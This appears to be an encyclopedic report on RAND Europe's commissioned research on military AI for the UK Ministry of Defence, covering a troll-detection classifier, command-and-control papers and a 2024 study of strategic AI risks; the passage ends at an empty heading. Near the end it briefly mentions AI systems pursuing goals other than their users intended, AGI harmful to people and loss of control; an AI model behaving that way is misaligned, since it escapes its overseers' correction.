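# RAND Europe's research on military AI for the UK Ministry of Defence

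## RAND Europe and its clients in UK defence

RAND Europe is a not-for-profit policy research organisation and the European arm of RAND, the American research institute in Santa Monica, California. Since 2020 it has published a series of studies for the UK government on artificial intelligence (AI) in defence. They cover hostile accounts on social media, how commanders direct military operations, and how military AI affects relations between rival states. The main client is the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), though the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) has also commissioned some of the work.

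### Structure

RAND Europe works from Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague through three legal entities. The Cambridge entity is a community interest company, a British type of company that must benefit the public. Defence is one of many subjects RAND Europe studies. The projects it listed in autumn 2026 included work on cocaine smuggling through Rotterdam, Dutch cannabis shops and English respiratory clinics.

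RAND Europe's tie to its American parent, the RAND Corporation, is clearest in publishing. The parent issues RAND Europe's reports in its own numbered series, and both follow the same rules on review and on naming funders. Jouan, Palicka and Black date the RAND Corporation's work on AI to the 1950s in *Written evidence submitted by RAND Europe*, a submission to the UK Parliament.

RAND Europe has carried out both classified and unclassified studies for the UK, according to the preface to its 2024 study of military AI. Readers cannot tell from the published studies how much classified work there is or whether any of it concerns AI.

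### The clients and the Global Strategic Partnership

Three bodies inside the MOD are most relevant to this research. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) sets the ministry's policy on developing, adopting and using AI. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the ministry's research laboratory. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), at Shrivenham in Oxfordshire, wrote the papers setting out how the armed forces expect to organise and fight. It did the same for Sweden, and a Swedish officer on its staff helped oversee some of RAND Europe's work. DCDC became Defence Futures on 1 July 2024.

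DCDC buys research through the Global Strategic Partnership (GSP), a consortium that RAND Europe leads. RAND Europe formed it to meet DCDC's need for research and analysis, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Research partnership visits Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC)* (2018). The International Institute for Strategic Studies and the University of Exeter joined the consortium, which could also call on the defence company QinetiQ, smaller consultancies such as Aleph Insights, and the military historian Hew Strachan. The consortium works under the Strategic Analysis Support Contract, and some of the papers use that name for the research team.

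Contracts for single studies can be small. Stotles' *Strategy Process Study Report*, a notice on a procurement website, lists a £41,996.75 RAND Europe contract to study why past strategies had failed. DCDC sponsored the study, which was unrelated to AI.

### How a commissioned study works

DCDC commissioned four papers on command and control from the GSP for delivery in 2023 and 2024. Command and control (C2) means the authority, people, processes and systems through which commanders direct and coordinate military forces. The papers describe the dealings with DCDC in some detail, so they are the best available example of the process.

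DCDC set the questions for the research. The first paper, *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), addresses four of them, from the likely operating environment to the new capabilities that C2 systems would need. DCDC also supplied the team's definitions of "command and control" and "complex". The researchers reviewed the literature, then tested interim findings with experts at the Swedish Defence University in Stockholm on 7 March 2023. MOD staff and two internal reviewers, Benedict Wilkinson and Erik Silfversten, commented on a draft.

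The fourth paper, *Command and Control in the Future* (Lucas, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), followed a similar process. It answered DCDC's questions about technology, about people and organisations, and about which old ways of working to retire. Contributors from the University of Exeter and Aleph Insights wrote parts of it, and the RAND team merged these into a single text. DCDC then hosted a seminar at Shrivenham on 12 December 2023, where specialists from NATO countries and Sweden discussed an early version, and the team revised the paper afterwards.

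Both the UK Ministry of Defence and RAND publish the research. The first and fourth papers are Crown copyright, so the state owns the text, while RAND sells or gives away copies under its own report numbers. In *Command and control in the future*, on its website, the ministry describes the series as "independent research papers" that feed into its own concept note. That note, Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25, appeared in September 2025.

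### The published studies and their sponsors

The two middle papers in the C2 series also came from DCDC. *The Defence C2 Enterprise* (Lucas, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) covered the organisations that may take part in an operation, and RAND Europe's *Conceptualising C2 as a Capability* treated C2 as something for the MOD to build and maintain as a whole.

The DAU and the FCDO jointly commissioned a separate study in March 2024. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) covers AI's risks and opportunities at the level of national advantage, alliances, and war or peace. RAND published it on 6 September 2024, and the government posted it on its site on 8 October under the heading "Independent report".

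In *Human–machine detection of online-based malign information*, Marcellino, Cox and colleagues (2020) used machine learning to find Russian "trolls", people who pose as ordinary users to stir up political argument. Dstl commissioned the study through the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), the MOD's channel for funding outside ideas.

The most recent entries come from RAND Europe's project list, which in late September 2026 showed a set of linked studies for the FCDO's Strategic Stability Programme. (Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or escalate towards nuclear war.) Next to that entry were projects on deliberate attacks against AI systems, non-nuclear command and control, and "novel effectors" (new kinds of weapon and other means of producing a military effect). The FCDO probably sponsored all three, but the list doesn't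 give a sponsor for each project.

| Published | Study | Subject | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Marcellino and colleagues | Machine detection of Russian trolls | Dstl, through DASA |
| January 2024 | Black and colleagues | C2 paper 1: complexity | DCDC, through the GSP |
| January 2024 | Lucas and colleagues | C2 paper 2: the organisations involved | DCDC, through the GSP |
| 2024 | RAND Europe | C2 paper 3: C2 as a capability | DCDC, through the GSP |
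| 2024 | Lucas and colleagues | C2 paper 4: technology, people and organisation | DCDC, through the GSP |
| September 2024 | Black and colleagues | Strategic effects of military AI | DAU and FCDO |
| September 2026 (project list) | RAND Europe | Attacks on AI systems, non-nuclear C2 and novel effectors | Probably FCDO |

### Dstl as sponsor and adviser

The troll study is the clearest case of Dstl paying RAND Europe for research on AI. RAND Europe carried it out in response to a DASA call for proposals to help the MOD develop behavioural analytics. It is also the most technical study in the table and the only one in which the researchers built and tested a model.

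The team started with a public dataset of 2,973,371 tweets by 2,848 accounts that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory", ran around the 2016 US presidential election. They extracted search terms for the audiences the trolls had targeted and used them to collect tweets from 1.9 million accounts. An algorithm then sorted the accounts into communities by how often they interacted. Two large groupings emerged, Hillary Clinton's supporters and Donald Trump's. The team identified 775 troll accounts within these groupings, posing as supporters of either candidate.

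The team then trained a classifier to distinguish four types of account: left-wing trolls, right-wing trolls, real liberals and real conservatives. It relied mainly on linguistic stance, meaning how language expresses attitude as opposed to topic. The team chose simple models over more powerful deep learning because analysts can inspect a simple model to see which writing habits identify a troll. Marcellino and colleagues report average accuracy of 71 per cent across the four types, and 87 per cent on the simpler task of separating trolls from real supporters. Right-wing trolls were easier to detect than left-wing ones. Conservatives wrote in more varied ways than liberals, which the researchers think made them harder to imitate.

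Those figures are good for a proof of concept, but a working detector would need to be more accurate because trolls were a tiny share of the accounts in the study. If the 87 per cent rate held equally for trolls and real users, a sweep of all 1.9 million accounts would catch about 670 trolls and wrongly flag nearly 250,000 real users. An analyst would need other evidence besides the model's output before acting on any single account. The data also come from only one platform and one American election. The researchers proposed testing the model on the Brexit debate and had collected tweets from January to March 2019 for this purpose, but they had not run the test by the time of publication.

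Dstl had hired RAND Europe before, on other subjects. *Innovation Models* (Freeman, Hellgren and colleagues, 2015) advised on how the MOD could make better use of outside ideas. Dstl commissioned that work, according to RAND Europe's *Using Innovation Models to Harness New Solutions for Defence*. In September 2019, DCDC asked RAND to help describe the value of defence to the public, and a more quantitative analysis for Dstl ran alongside that project.

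Dstl advised on the C2 papers. The acknowledgements in the first paper include Peter Houghton of Dstl, and those in the fourth include Houghton and a Dstl colleague, Jack McEvoy. Houghton also contributed a background note, *Complexity Implications for Defence, and Command and Control* (2024), to the same DCDC project. The C2 papers name DCDC, not Dstl, as the commissioning body, and the 2024 study of military AI names the DAU and the FCDO.

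The laboratory has many other suppliers for its own AI research. Dstl's *AI and data science* lists partnerships with the Alan Turing Institute, Google Cloud, Microsoft and several universities, on work such as missile-threat software for warships and AI for uncrewed vehicles. Much of that work is engineering, whereas RAND Europe mostly sells policy analysis. This may be why bodies that write policy and concepts have sponsored its work in this field more often than Dstl has.

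### The 2022 Defence AI Strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) set out its AI policy in June 2022 in the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The strategy defines AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies" that may let machines do work that would otherwise require a human or animal mind, especially when they learn that work from data. The definition covers everything from stock control to weapons.

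Payne (2022), in *Bright Prospects*, a study for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, argues that that breadth leaves room for many technologies, but that reform efforts may lose focus when so much counts as AI. Payne also questions using human intelligence as the standard. Software that rapidly exploits weaknesses in an enemy's computers makes different kinds of decisions from a person, so a definition based on human tasks may miss what is new about it.

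The MOD set itself four objectives:

- to become an "AI ready" organisation;
- to adopt and exploit AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage;
- to strengthen the UK's defence and security AI industry and research base;
- to shape global AI developments so that they promote security, stability and democratic values.

Being "AI ready" depends largely on people and data. The ministry promised training for leaders and staff, new career paths for specialists, better data management, and a Defence AI Centre to lead on research and technical questions. Under the strategy, the DAU and the Defence AI Centre jointly keep the overall effort coherent while each part of the ministry pursues the uses most relevant to it, with no single person or body in charge of AI in defence.

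The MOD divided its adoption of AI into "AI Now", mature techniques to roll out in the near term, and "AI Next", research that might prove useful later. Its showcase for AI Now was Exercise Spring Storm in Estonia in May 2021, where soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine-learning system to process information on terrain and surroundings. Dstl and the Army had developed the system with industry. The MOD reported that the system cut planning time significantly and produced results at least as good as the human team's.

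The international objective is closest to the 2024 study for the DAU and the FCDO. It commits the UK to influencing norms and standards, countering the spread of harmful technology and seeking dialogue that lowers the risk of miscalculation between states. The ministry also promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks", and to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons however it uses AI elsewhere. The DAU and the FCDO wanted the 2024 study and its follow-up work to inform the UK's strategy for international engagement.

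### Independence

A ministry that pays for research on its own policy has a stake in the findings, and the researchers want to win the next contract. To address this concern, RAND puts its research reports through peer review, requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest, and names the funder of the research it publishes. Its reports carry a notice that they "do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its research clients and sponsors".

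These safeguards cover some risks better than others. Peer review can catch weak evidence and bad reasoning, but by then the client has already chosen the question. In the C2 series, DCDC also supplied key definitions, hosted the seminar on the fourth paper and saw drafts. The papers thank MOD staff for their feedback but don't list what changed as a result. The disclaimer means that the MOD need not agree with RAND Europe, but it doesn't show how much the MOD influenced the text. Commercial interest can also show in what a study recommends. Marcellino and colleagues end by proposing further development of their own tool, which they would carry out themselves. The proposal may well be sound, and they suggest that it would be useful to Dstl's customers.

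In evidence to a House of Commons defence sub-committee, which RAND Europe dates to 17 January 2024, Jouan and colleagues openly criticised the MOD's 2022 AI strategy. They wrote that it lacked detail on the changes to organisation, careers and culture that an "AI ready" ministry would need. They found the MOD's priorities open-ended and hard to assess, and noted that its equipment plan for 2022 to 2032 never mentioned AI by name, although it included systems that depend on it. They also saw a mismatch in procurement because technical knowledge of AI was mostly held by Dstl and the Defence AI Centre, while officials in the front-line commands decided what to buy.

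Two months later the DAU, whose field this was, commissioned RAND Europe to study military AI, with James Black, one of the three critics, as lead author. RAND Europe had evidently kept the client despite the public criticism, which was about delivery. Jouan and colleagues called the MOD's priorities "rightly ambitious" and wanted them carried out better. It is easier to tell a paying ministry this than to tell it that it should adopt less AI, or do so more slowly.

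## Command and control with AI: the 2023–2024 papers for the MOD

DCDC wanted the four *Command and Control in the Future* papers to help it replace its 2017 concept for C2. They look ahead to about 2040. AI is one of many subjects they cover, along with recruitment, military culture, encryption and the design of headquarters.

The researchers treat C2 as a "socio-technical system", in which people, organisations and machines depend on one another. An AI tool is one part of that system, so whether it improves a decision also depends on the staff who read its output, the rules on who may act on it, and the communications links that supply its data.

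### Complexity and the limits of prediction

In the opening paper, Black and colleagues found no agreed definition of complexity in the literature, so they adopted DCDC's description. A complex system has emergent properties, meaning behaviour that arises when its parts interact and that no part has alone. It is also often non-linear, so a small change can have a disproportionate or unpredictable effect.

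A machine with many parts is complicated, rather than complex, if an expert can trace cause and effect through them. In a complex adaptive system, the parts also learn and change their behaviour. Black and colleagues give nations and social organisations as examples, and note that many analysts see warfare as one too.

This limits prediction by both people and machines. Suppose an AI system has learned from a year of data how an enemy moves its artillery. Once British forces use the forecasts to hit the guns, the enemy has a reason to move them differently, which would make the forecasts less accurate. More data on the old pattern would not help. Analysts may also disagree about which model of the enemy is right, how likely each outcome is, or how to value the outcomes. Researchers call this "deep uncertainty", which faster computers do not remove.

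Black and colleagues therefore prefer a plan that holds up across many possible futures to one that is ideal for the likeliest future. In a method called robust decision making, analysts use a computer model to test each plan against a wide range of scenarios, sometimes thousands. Suppose plan A scores 10 if the enemy attacks from the north and 0 if it attacks from the south, while plan B scores 7 and 6. Plan A has the higher expected score only if the chance of a northern attack is above two-thirds, so a commander who trusts an estimate of 80 per cent should pick A. If nobody can defend any estimate, B is safer because it falls at most 3 points short of the better plan, while A can fall 6 points short.

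They also recommend tackling complex problems in small steps, by probing the situation, observing how it responds and then adjusting. Some of the information a commander needs does not exist until somebody acts, so no AI system can extract it from existing data.

Black and colleagues decline to confirm the common official claim that the world is becoming more complex, because nobody has an objective measure of complexity. People may see their own period as unusually hard, academics may be following a fashion, or politicians may be asking more of the armed forces than existing C2 can deliver. The researchers think it matters little whether complexity is increasing, since current C2 copes badly with complex problems either way. Their argument depends heavily on this claim about current C2, which they support mainly with other writers' work and expert opinion.

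### The C2 enterprise

The second paper's "C2 enterprise" includes both civilian and military organisations. Lucas and colleagues drew on earlier research for the MOD and allied defence ministries, and discussed interim findings with experts in Canberra in June 2023. They conclude that no single fixed structure will work, because different crises need different partners and the MOD will often have to assemble or change the group quickly.

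The MOD can order a brigade to move, but it cannot command an ally, a company or another ministry, so officers will need to persuade and bargain with them. Black and colleagues warn that civilians may defer to military planners just because the military has more planning staff and written procedures, even when its methods do not suit the problem.

Lucas and colleagues describe several trade-offs that will recur. Central direction keeps everyone working to the same purpose, but local freedom lets people react faster. Secrecy protects forces, but it also prevents partners from helping with problems they aren't allowed to see. It limits shared AI tools too, because they can only use the data that each organisation is willing to put into them. In the final paper, Lucas and colleagues suggest attaching security controls to each piece of data instead of to the whole network, so that a civilian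 official could use the same system as a general but see less of the data.

### C2 as a capability

In the third paper, Ellis and colleagues argue that the MOD should manage C2 as a capability. In British military usage, a capability includes equipment and the training, people, doctrine, organisation and supplies that make it useful. They think C2 needs continuous development, but the MOD has tended to see it as a set of separate activities. They tested a draft on 4 October 2023 at a seminar held in Shrivenham and online.

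Much of the papers' advice concerns organisational change. They borrow frameworks from business and suggest protected spaces where staff can experiment and fail without serious consequences. They also warn that many defence transformation programmes fail, and that culture is harder to change than formal structure.

In the final paper, Lucas and colleagues describe a failed American system that supports this argument. The US Army's Battle Command Sustainment Support System gave units a three-dimensional map of supplies and forces, along with decision-support tools. The Army deployed it widely, but personnel largely went back to spreadsheets and simple databases. In interviews, they said the system frustrated them, and some had barely used it.

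### What AI could do in a headquarters

In the final paper, Lucas and colleagues expect AI to combine data from many sensors, track vehicles and supplies, raise alarms, summarise documents and suggest courses of action. They favour human-machine teaming, in which the machine adds to a person's abilities, over automation that replaces the person.

One form of teaming is interactive optimisation. Staff first tell the software what they can decide, what they want to achieve and what limits they face. The software then produces several possible plans. The staff either choose one or explain what is wrong with them, in which case the software produces more. The first step is the weak point, because in war a headquarters may lack the time or information to describe its problem accurately.

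In interactive machine learning, users help train the model. They set parameters, examine early results and correct them over several rounds. This could help when neither the staff nor the machine can fully interpret a large body of data. But users often struggle to correct a system whose output they cannot understand.

The evidence that human-AI teaming works comes mostly from outside the military. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis in which doctors and AI together did better than either alone. That result may not carry over to a military headquarters, because an enemy may try to deceive it and, unlike doctors who can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, it may never learn whether another plan would have worked better.

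They also cite MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules in advance, as a sign that machines can quickly outdo people at solving problems. Those games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and Black and colleagues themselves warn against treating rivalry between states as that kind of game. A report on the war in Ukraine is more relevant. According to Lucas and colleagues, it found that AI helped military decisions only when analysts who understood the context worked with it.

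### Judgement, trust and accountability

In these papers, the commander still decides what the operation is for, how much risk is acceptable and whether an attack is lawful and right. Lucas and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI consistently failed to capture the moral side of such decisions. Black and colleagues want a person "in" or "on the loop" for major operational decisions, above all on the use of force. A person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system and can step in to stop it.

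Human supervision of AI only helps if the supervisor knows when to doubt its output. Black and colleagues describe a dilemma in which commanders want AI to reduce their uncertainty but must then worry about whether it is working. A clear display can make this worse by giving commanders too much confidence in a forecast. The researchers hope that "explainable" AI, which shows some of the reasons for its output, will help, but they acknowledge that the MOD still lacks good ways to test systems that can give different answers to the same question.

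Trust also depends on skills. Lucas and colleagues want a tool's users to help design and test it, and to keep training on it afterwards. The MOD needs technical specialists for this, and has to compete with private companies for them. The researchers hope that AI will make up for staff shortages, but it may worsen them in the short run, since every new system needs skilled people to check it.

Accountability gets less attention. Lucas and colleagues state that using force without sufficient human input violates international humanitarian law, and they want the C2 enterprise to be accountable to a specific ethical framework. They do not settle how much input is sufficient, or who would be accountable for a death if a commander followed bad advice from a machine.

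Black and colleagues expect some opponents to let machines act without waiting for a human commander, which could make those opponents faster. They advise the UK to disrupt those systems or seek an advantage elsewhere, and see no need for it to relax its own limits.

### When data or communications fail

An enemy can corrupt the data an AI system learns from, or jam the links that keep it up to date. Language models can also invent facts. Lucas and colleagues recommend human checks on the models' output and clear rules on when staff may use generated text in place of original sources.

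The researchers argue that if the AI fails altogether, a headquarters can keep working as long as human analysis remains at the core of its decisions. Their source is a study of failed decision support in Formula 1 racing, which is suggestive, but racing is very different from war. They also recognise that a sudden loss of the AI could cause panic or paralysis in a staff that has come to rely on it. They propose regular practice without the system, and old equipment could stay in service as a backup.

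Black and colleagues point out that protection and backups have drawbacks. A heavily protected headquarters is harder to move or hide. Spreading the staff over several sites makes them harder to destroy, but an enemy may detect the signals the sites send each other. Spare systems take money from other things and may never be needed.

### An illustration: a headquarters in a crisis

This invented example applies the methods and trade-offs in the papers. A headquarters in Britain has to evacuate 1,200 British nationals from a coastal city as fighting spreads. It works with the FCDO, an airline, a shipping company and a charity, but cannot command any of them.

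The staff use interactive optimisation. They enter the capacity of each route: 400 people a day by air, 300 by road to the border and 200 by sea. They have enough troops to protect two routes. The software recommends the airport and the road, which together would get everyone out in under two days.

An FCDO official objects that military convoys could lead the neighbouring country to close its border. The software had treated the road's capacity as fixed, but it depended on how the neighbour reacted to the plan. The staff rule out the road, and the software now recommends using the airport and the port, which would take two full days.

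The commander still has to judge whether the official is right and whether the slower plan is worth the extra danger to people waiting in the city. The charity also needs to know where the troops will be, but its staff have no security clearance.

On the first afternoon, jamming cuts the link to the city. Shelling has closed the port, but the screen still shows it as open because that was the last report. If the headquarters trusts the screen, it will keep planning around a port nobody can use. The teams on the ground can cope if they know the commander's aim, have the authority to redirect people and have practised working without the system. A display that showed the age of each report would also help.

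Lucas and colleagues also consider a very different case, a headquarters that directs artillery. It has to hit enemy guns before they fire again or move away. Its decisions may be complicated, but they are less complex than those of a strategic headquarters, and a quick decision on imperfect information is often better than a slow one. The researchers therefore accept much more automation than in a strategic headquarters, possibly with people on the loop instead of in it. The artillery headquarters also needs constant data, which makes it easier to detect, so it has to move often and use decoys. A strategic headquarters, by contrast, needs time, a wider range of experts and a well-hidden site, ideally out of reach of enemy weapons.

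This comparison is the most practical part of the series because it ties the amount of automation to the kind of decision. It also exposes the gap on accountability, since a supervisor with a few seconds to veto an artillery strike may have little real control over it, and the researchers don't say whether so little control would meet the legal standard they set out.

### DCDC's note on human-machine decisions

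In May 2024 DCDC released a short note on how people and machines make decisions together, one of five it made available unedited for the same project. The note places decisions on a scale from a person alone to a machine alone. Where a decision belongs depends on the time available, the quality of the data, the law, the risk and the level of trust, among other things. The note assigns improvisation and judgement to people, and quick, repetitive or deductive work to machines.

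This is close to RAND Europe's position, but the note covers some technical problems in more depth. For instance, it explains how developers might make a model "unlearn" corrupted data, and why the method is still too uncertain for uses where mistakes could kill. It also raises the question of how far back along the chain of development blame should extend after a fully autonomous system makes a disastrous decision, but doesn't answer it either.

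The two differ more in their starting points. The note presents the growing use of human-machine teaming in decisions as inevitable and desirable. Lucas and colleagues warn against assuming that technology will determine the future of C2, and expect people and organisations to shape it at least as much. In their view, the MOD can still decide that a particular tool isn't worth having.

### How far the conclusions can guide action

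The series ends with implications for the MOD, which should expect to run several C2 systems in parallel, agree on measures of what "good" looks like, compete harder for skilled staff, and distrust any promise of a technological "silver bullet". The researchers say that choosing specific technologies or structures was outside their scope. This is reasonable for papers meant to inform a concept, but it leaves most of the hard choices to the MOD.

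The case for parallel systems is strong in principle, because the artillery and strategic headquarters need different things. The MOD would still have to decide how many systems it can afford and who orders the switch between them when communications fail.

In the first paper, Black and colleagues found that neither theorists nor practitioners have robust measures of whether a decision worked when the problem is non-linear. Lucas and colleagues nonetheless ask the MOD to agree on such measures, without proposing any. The ministry could start with simpler ones, such as how long a headquarters takes to recover after losing its AI tools in an exercise. That would measure resilience, but not whether the decisions were good.

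The advice on staff is more specific. Lucas and colleagues want career paths that let specialists win promotion without leaving technical work. They cite RAND research in which most of the US Air Force personnel interviewed supported this flexibility. They also cite the 2023 Haythornthwaite Review of British military careers, which made similar recommendations. RAND Europe was heavily involved in that review, so it is not fully independent support. The most concrete proposal in the list is to put one senior official in charge of C2, with the authority and resources to coordinate it.

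The American supply system is good evidence for the "silver bullet" warning, but the researchers do not always follow their own advice. Their examples of promising technology include a battlefield data system from the defence company Leidos and "wetware", computers that combine silicon chips with living neurons. They rely largely on Leidos's own material for the data system, and partly on the companies developing wetware for their account of it. They report that wetware may learn complex tasks faster than AI and say it could give troops a competitive advantage, but they cite no military trial to support either claim.

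## Strategic risks of military AI: the 2024 study and later work on stability

*Strategic competition in the age of AI*, the 2024 study for the DAU and the FCDO, is about how military AI could change which countries gain power, how they deter each other, and whether a crisis between them becomes a war. Black and colleagues thought the debate had concentrated on "killer robots" and threats to human survival, with too little attention to everyday uses such as logistics and procurement, and to indirect effects that may matter more in the long run.

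### A one-month study

The researchers had four weeks for the study. They drew up a list of 1,500 publications and reviewed about 200 of them. They interviewed 54 people from government, international bodies, defence companies, AI firms, universities and think tanks. They also used material from seven outside workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries then under way. They found no generally accepted framework for the strategic effects of military AI, so they built one and revised it in consultation with the MOD and the FCDO.

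The sponsors commented on the work throughout, and at least one FCDO official was also an interviewee. This involvement probably made the framework more useful to officials, but it also means that their approval is weak evidence that the framework is right.

Black and colleagues list "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects among their most important findings and say that governments should revise the ranking of risks as evidence improves. They did not try to predict how the technology would develop, because they expected such predictions to be wrong.

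### From potential to results

The framework starts with a single state's "potential for advantage", meaning the raw resources it can draw on. These include its society, economy, defence organisations and industry, and military capability. AI can strengthen or weaken each one. For example, it may improve public services and make armies larger, but also put people out of work and draw skilled staff away to Silicon Valley.

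The next step is "propensity for advantage", which is how efficiently a state turns its resources into results. Two countries might have the same number of AI engineers and chips, but the one whose ministries share data and buy software quickly will get more out of them. Propensity covers making a strategy, coordinating the people who carry it out, and using diplomatic, information, military and economic means. It also covers the signals a state sends and how well it reads those of other states. How the state performs in a particular crisis or war depends partly on its opponents and on luck.

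Black and colleagues then trace how these effects differ between superpowers, medium powers such as the UK, and small states; between democracies and authoritarian governments; and between states and other groups. They also trace how the effects differ across situations, from cooperation between allies to deterrence, crisis, and conventional and nuclear war. Together, these effects change the international system, which in turn changes what states compete over.

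This works well as a checklist, but it doesn't show which of two opposite effects will be stronger. The researchers write that AI could lift millions of people in poorer countries out of poverty, and also that automation could remove the cheap-labour advantage those countries rely on to develop. They warn that the MOD could adopt AI too hastily or too slowly. A minister choosing a budget would need to know which of these outcomes are more likely.

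### Following a deepfake through the framework

Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) are one of the study's most pressing concerns, because they could distort military decisions in a crisis. In a hypothetical example, British warships are facing a rival navy in a disputed strait when a fake video appears online showing a British admiral ordering an attack at dawn.

Britain's potential for advantage hardly changes at first because it still has the same ships and crews. If people believe the video, protests at home and a jump in cargo insurance costs may harm its society and economy. The damage to its propensity is more immediate because officials have to establish that the video is fake, agree on a statement and get it to the rival before dawn. AI tools could help them trace the video, but a tool that collects online reports could also pass it to commanders as real intelligence.

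Signalling is the most dangerous part because the rival's analysts see the video alongside real ship movements. If the British ships spread out to protect themselves, the analysts may think they are preparing for the attack.

The type of actor also matters. As a medium power, Britain needs its allies to believe its denial. An authoritarian rival can block a video at home more easily than a democracy can, and Biometric Update's *RAND warns of hostile use of AI deepfakes, risks to privacy, democracy* highlights the study's warning that countermeasures may affect privacy and free speech. A small group with no navy could also make the video.

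The episode starts as a hostile act short of war. It becomes a test of deterrence and crisis management, and then a conventional battle if someone fires. If the rival fears for its nuclear-armed submarines, the conflict could turn nuclear. Even if the ships withdraw, both governments may trust recordings less in future, including those of real truce offers.

Working through the case this way shows where a government could intervene. For example, agreeing in advance on a secure line between the two navies might help more than building a better deepfake detector.

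A 2026 Alan Turing Institute report warned that people increasingly use AI to spread disinformation and incite violence after terror attacks and similar events (reported in Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). This adds civilian evidence for the study's concern about public trust, but it doesn't show that a deepfake has changed a military decision.

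### The ten priority issues

Black and colleagues chose ten issues for action. Many of them could also bring advantages to a country that adapts quickly.

| Level | Issue | Main concern or opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| National | Economic disruption and warfare | Job losses, unstable markets, attacks on automated trading |
| National | Information manipulation | Loss of public trust, bad decisions in a crisis |
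| National | Defence productivity, mass and lethality | Larger and deadlier forces for those who adapt, decline for those who do not |
| International | Erosion of the rules-based order | Weaker treaties and institutions such as the UN |
| International | AI-enabled repression | Mass surveillance, and exports of it to other governments |
| International | Stronger non-state actors | Groups that can challenge armies or, at worst, make bioweapons |
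| International | Offence–defence balance | Attack may become easier than defence, or the reverse |
| International | Escalation | Misread signals turn a crisis into a war |
| International | Nuclear weapons | Less stable deterrence |
| Long-term trend | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Systems that match or exceed people across many tasks and may pursue goals harmful to them |

The researchers assessed impact at three levels. A "significant" issue could put a country at a disadvantage in rivalry short of war, a "severe" one could put it at a disadvantage in conventional war, and a "catastrophic" one could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence.

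These ratings measure harm but not likelihood, which limits their use for setting budgets. Suppose the MOD has to divide money between countering a deepfake campaign that is almost certain to happen and countering a terrorist bioweapon with a small but unknown chance of being used. The bioweapon would clearly do more harm, but the MOD couldn't work out from the ratings how much to spend on each. The researchers could hardly have produced sound probabilities in a month, and falsely precise ones might have been worse than none.

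The evidence for individual judgements is also uneven. The researchers cite a single interview for the claim that experts are worried about AI in nuclear command, although they say the literature also supports it.

### Escalation and nuclear deterrence

Governments in a crisis have to guess each other's aims from imperfect signals. When both sides use AI, each also has to guess how the other side's AI will interpret a signal and how far the other side's leaders will trust it. According to Black and colleagues, wargames by RAND and others showed that crises could escalate quickly when players feared, rightly or wrongly, that AI gave an opponent a decisive advantage, such as the ability to strike first. However, players face no real consequences, so wargames are better at showing how escalation might happen than how often it would.

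As in the C2 papers, the researchers see more opportunity for humans to approve strategic decisions than decisions in fast combat. The exception is the response to a possible nuclear attack, when leaders may have very little time.

AI can increase the risk of nuclear escalation even when it does not control nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that AI in conventional forces could shorten the time for decisions and push leaders towards acting on recommendations that nobody can explain. Autonomous systems that can find and attack nuclear forces are another danger, because nuclear deterrence depends on "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after being hit. A state that expects to lose its weapons in a first attack has a reason to use them early.

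Nuclear stability has worsened since 2024, mostly for reasons other than AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to an extension. These events make the study's warning more urgent but do not confirm its account of what AI would do.

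The offence–defence balance is also unsettled. Black and colleagues declined to say whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, since each side will try to deceive and disrupt the other's systems. A later report from RAND in the United States, Burdette's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, breaks the problem into smaller contests, such as hiding against finding and quantity against quality. Burdette writes that researchers are still at an early stage of understanding how AI will change fighting, which supports the 2024 study's caution.

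### Non-state actors

Private companies develop most AI for commercial use, and it spreads much faster than fighter aircraft or missiles. Black and colleagues therefore expected AI to give armed groups and criminals abilities that only states used to have.

This is already happening in cybercrime. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing a mass attack through a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to develop a way to exploit it. The case supports the general judgement about non-state actors, but it provides little evidence about bioweapons, the study's worst case, because making a weapon requires materials and laboratory work as well as information.

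### Artificial general intelligence

The study is most out of date on AGI. In 2024, Black and colleagues called it "largely theoretical at this point", but still listed it among the ten priorities and wanted governments to prepare for it. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) said humanity was approaching the technological capacity to build AGI, and expected the race between the United States and China to intensify. By December 2026, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) was urging the UK to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI.

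*Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026), a chapter by the 2024 study's lead author, discusses an escalating race for advanced AI or AGI as a risk to international peace. Most of the chapter's other concerns match the 2024 list, including deadlier forces, a changing offence–defence balance and stronger non-state actors. This overlap shows that Black still holds these views after two years of rapid progress, but it is not independent support for them.

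The researchers were also cautious in 2024 about AI's ability to plan in unfamiliar situations. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects lack of trust to replace weak capability as the main limit on military AI. An enemy might tamper with a system, or the system might pursue something other than what its users intended. Both problems appear in the 2024 study, and they become more serious as armed forces give AI more to do.

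CNAS adds that a dispute in early 2026 between the American defence department and the AI company Anthropic stemmed partly from different views on how to handle unreliable models. The dispute fits Black and colleagues' warning in the study that defence ministries would have much less power over AI companies than over traditional arms manufacturers, and would need to work with them more closely than an ordinary customer would.

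### Three groups of measures

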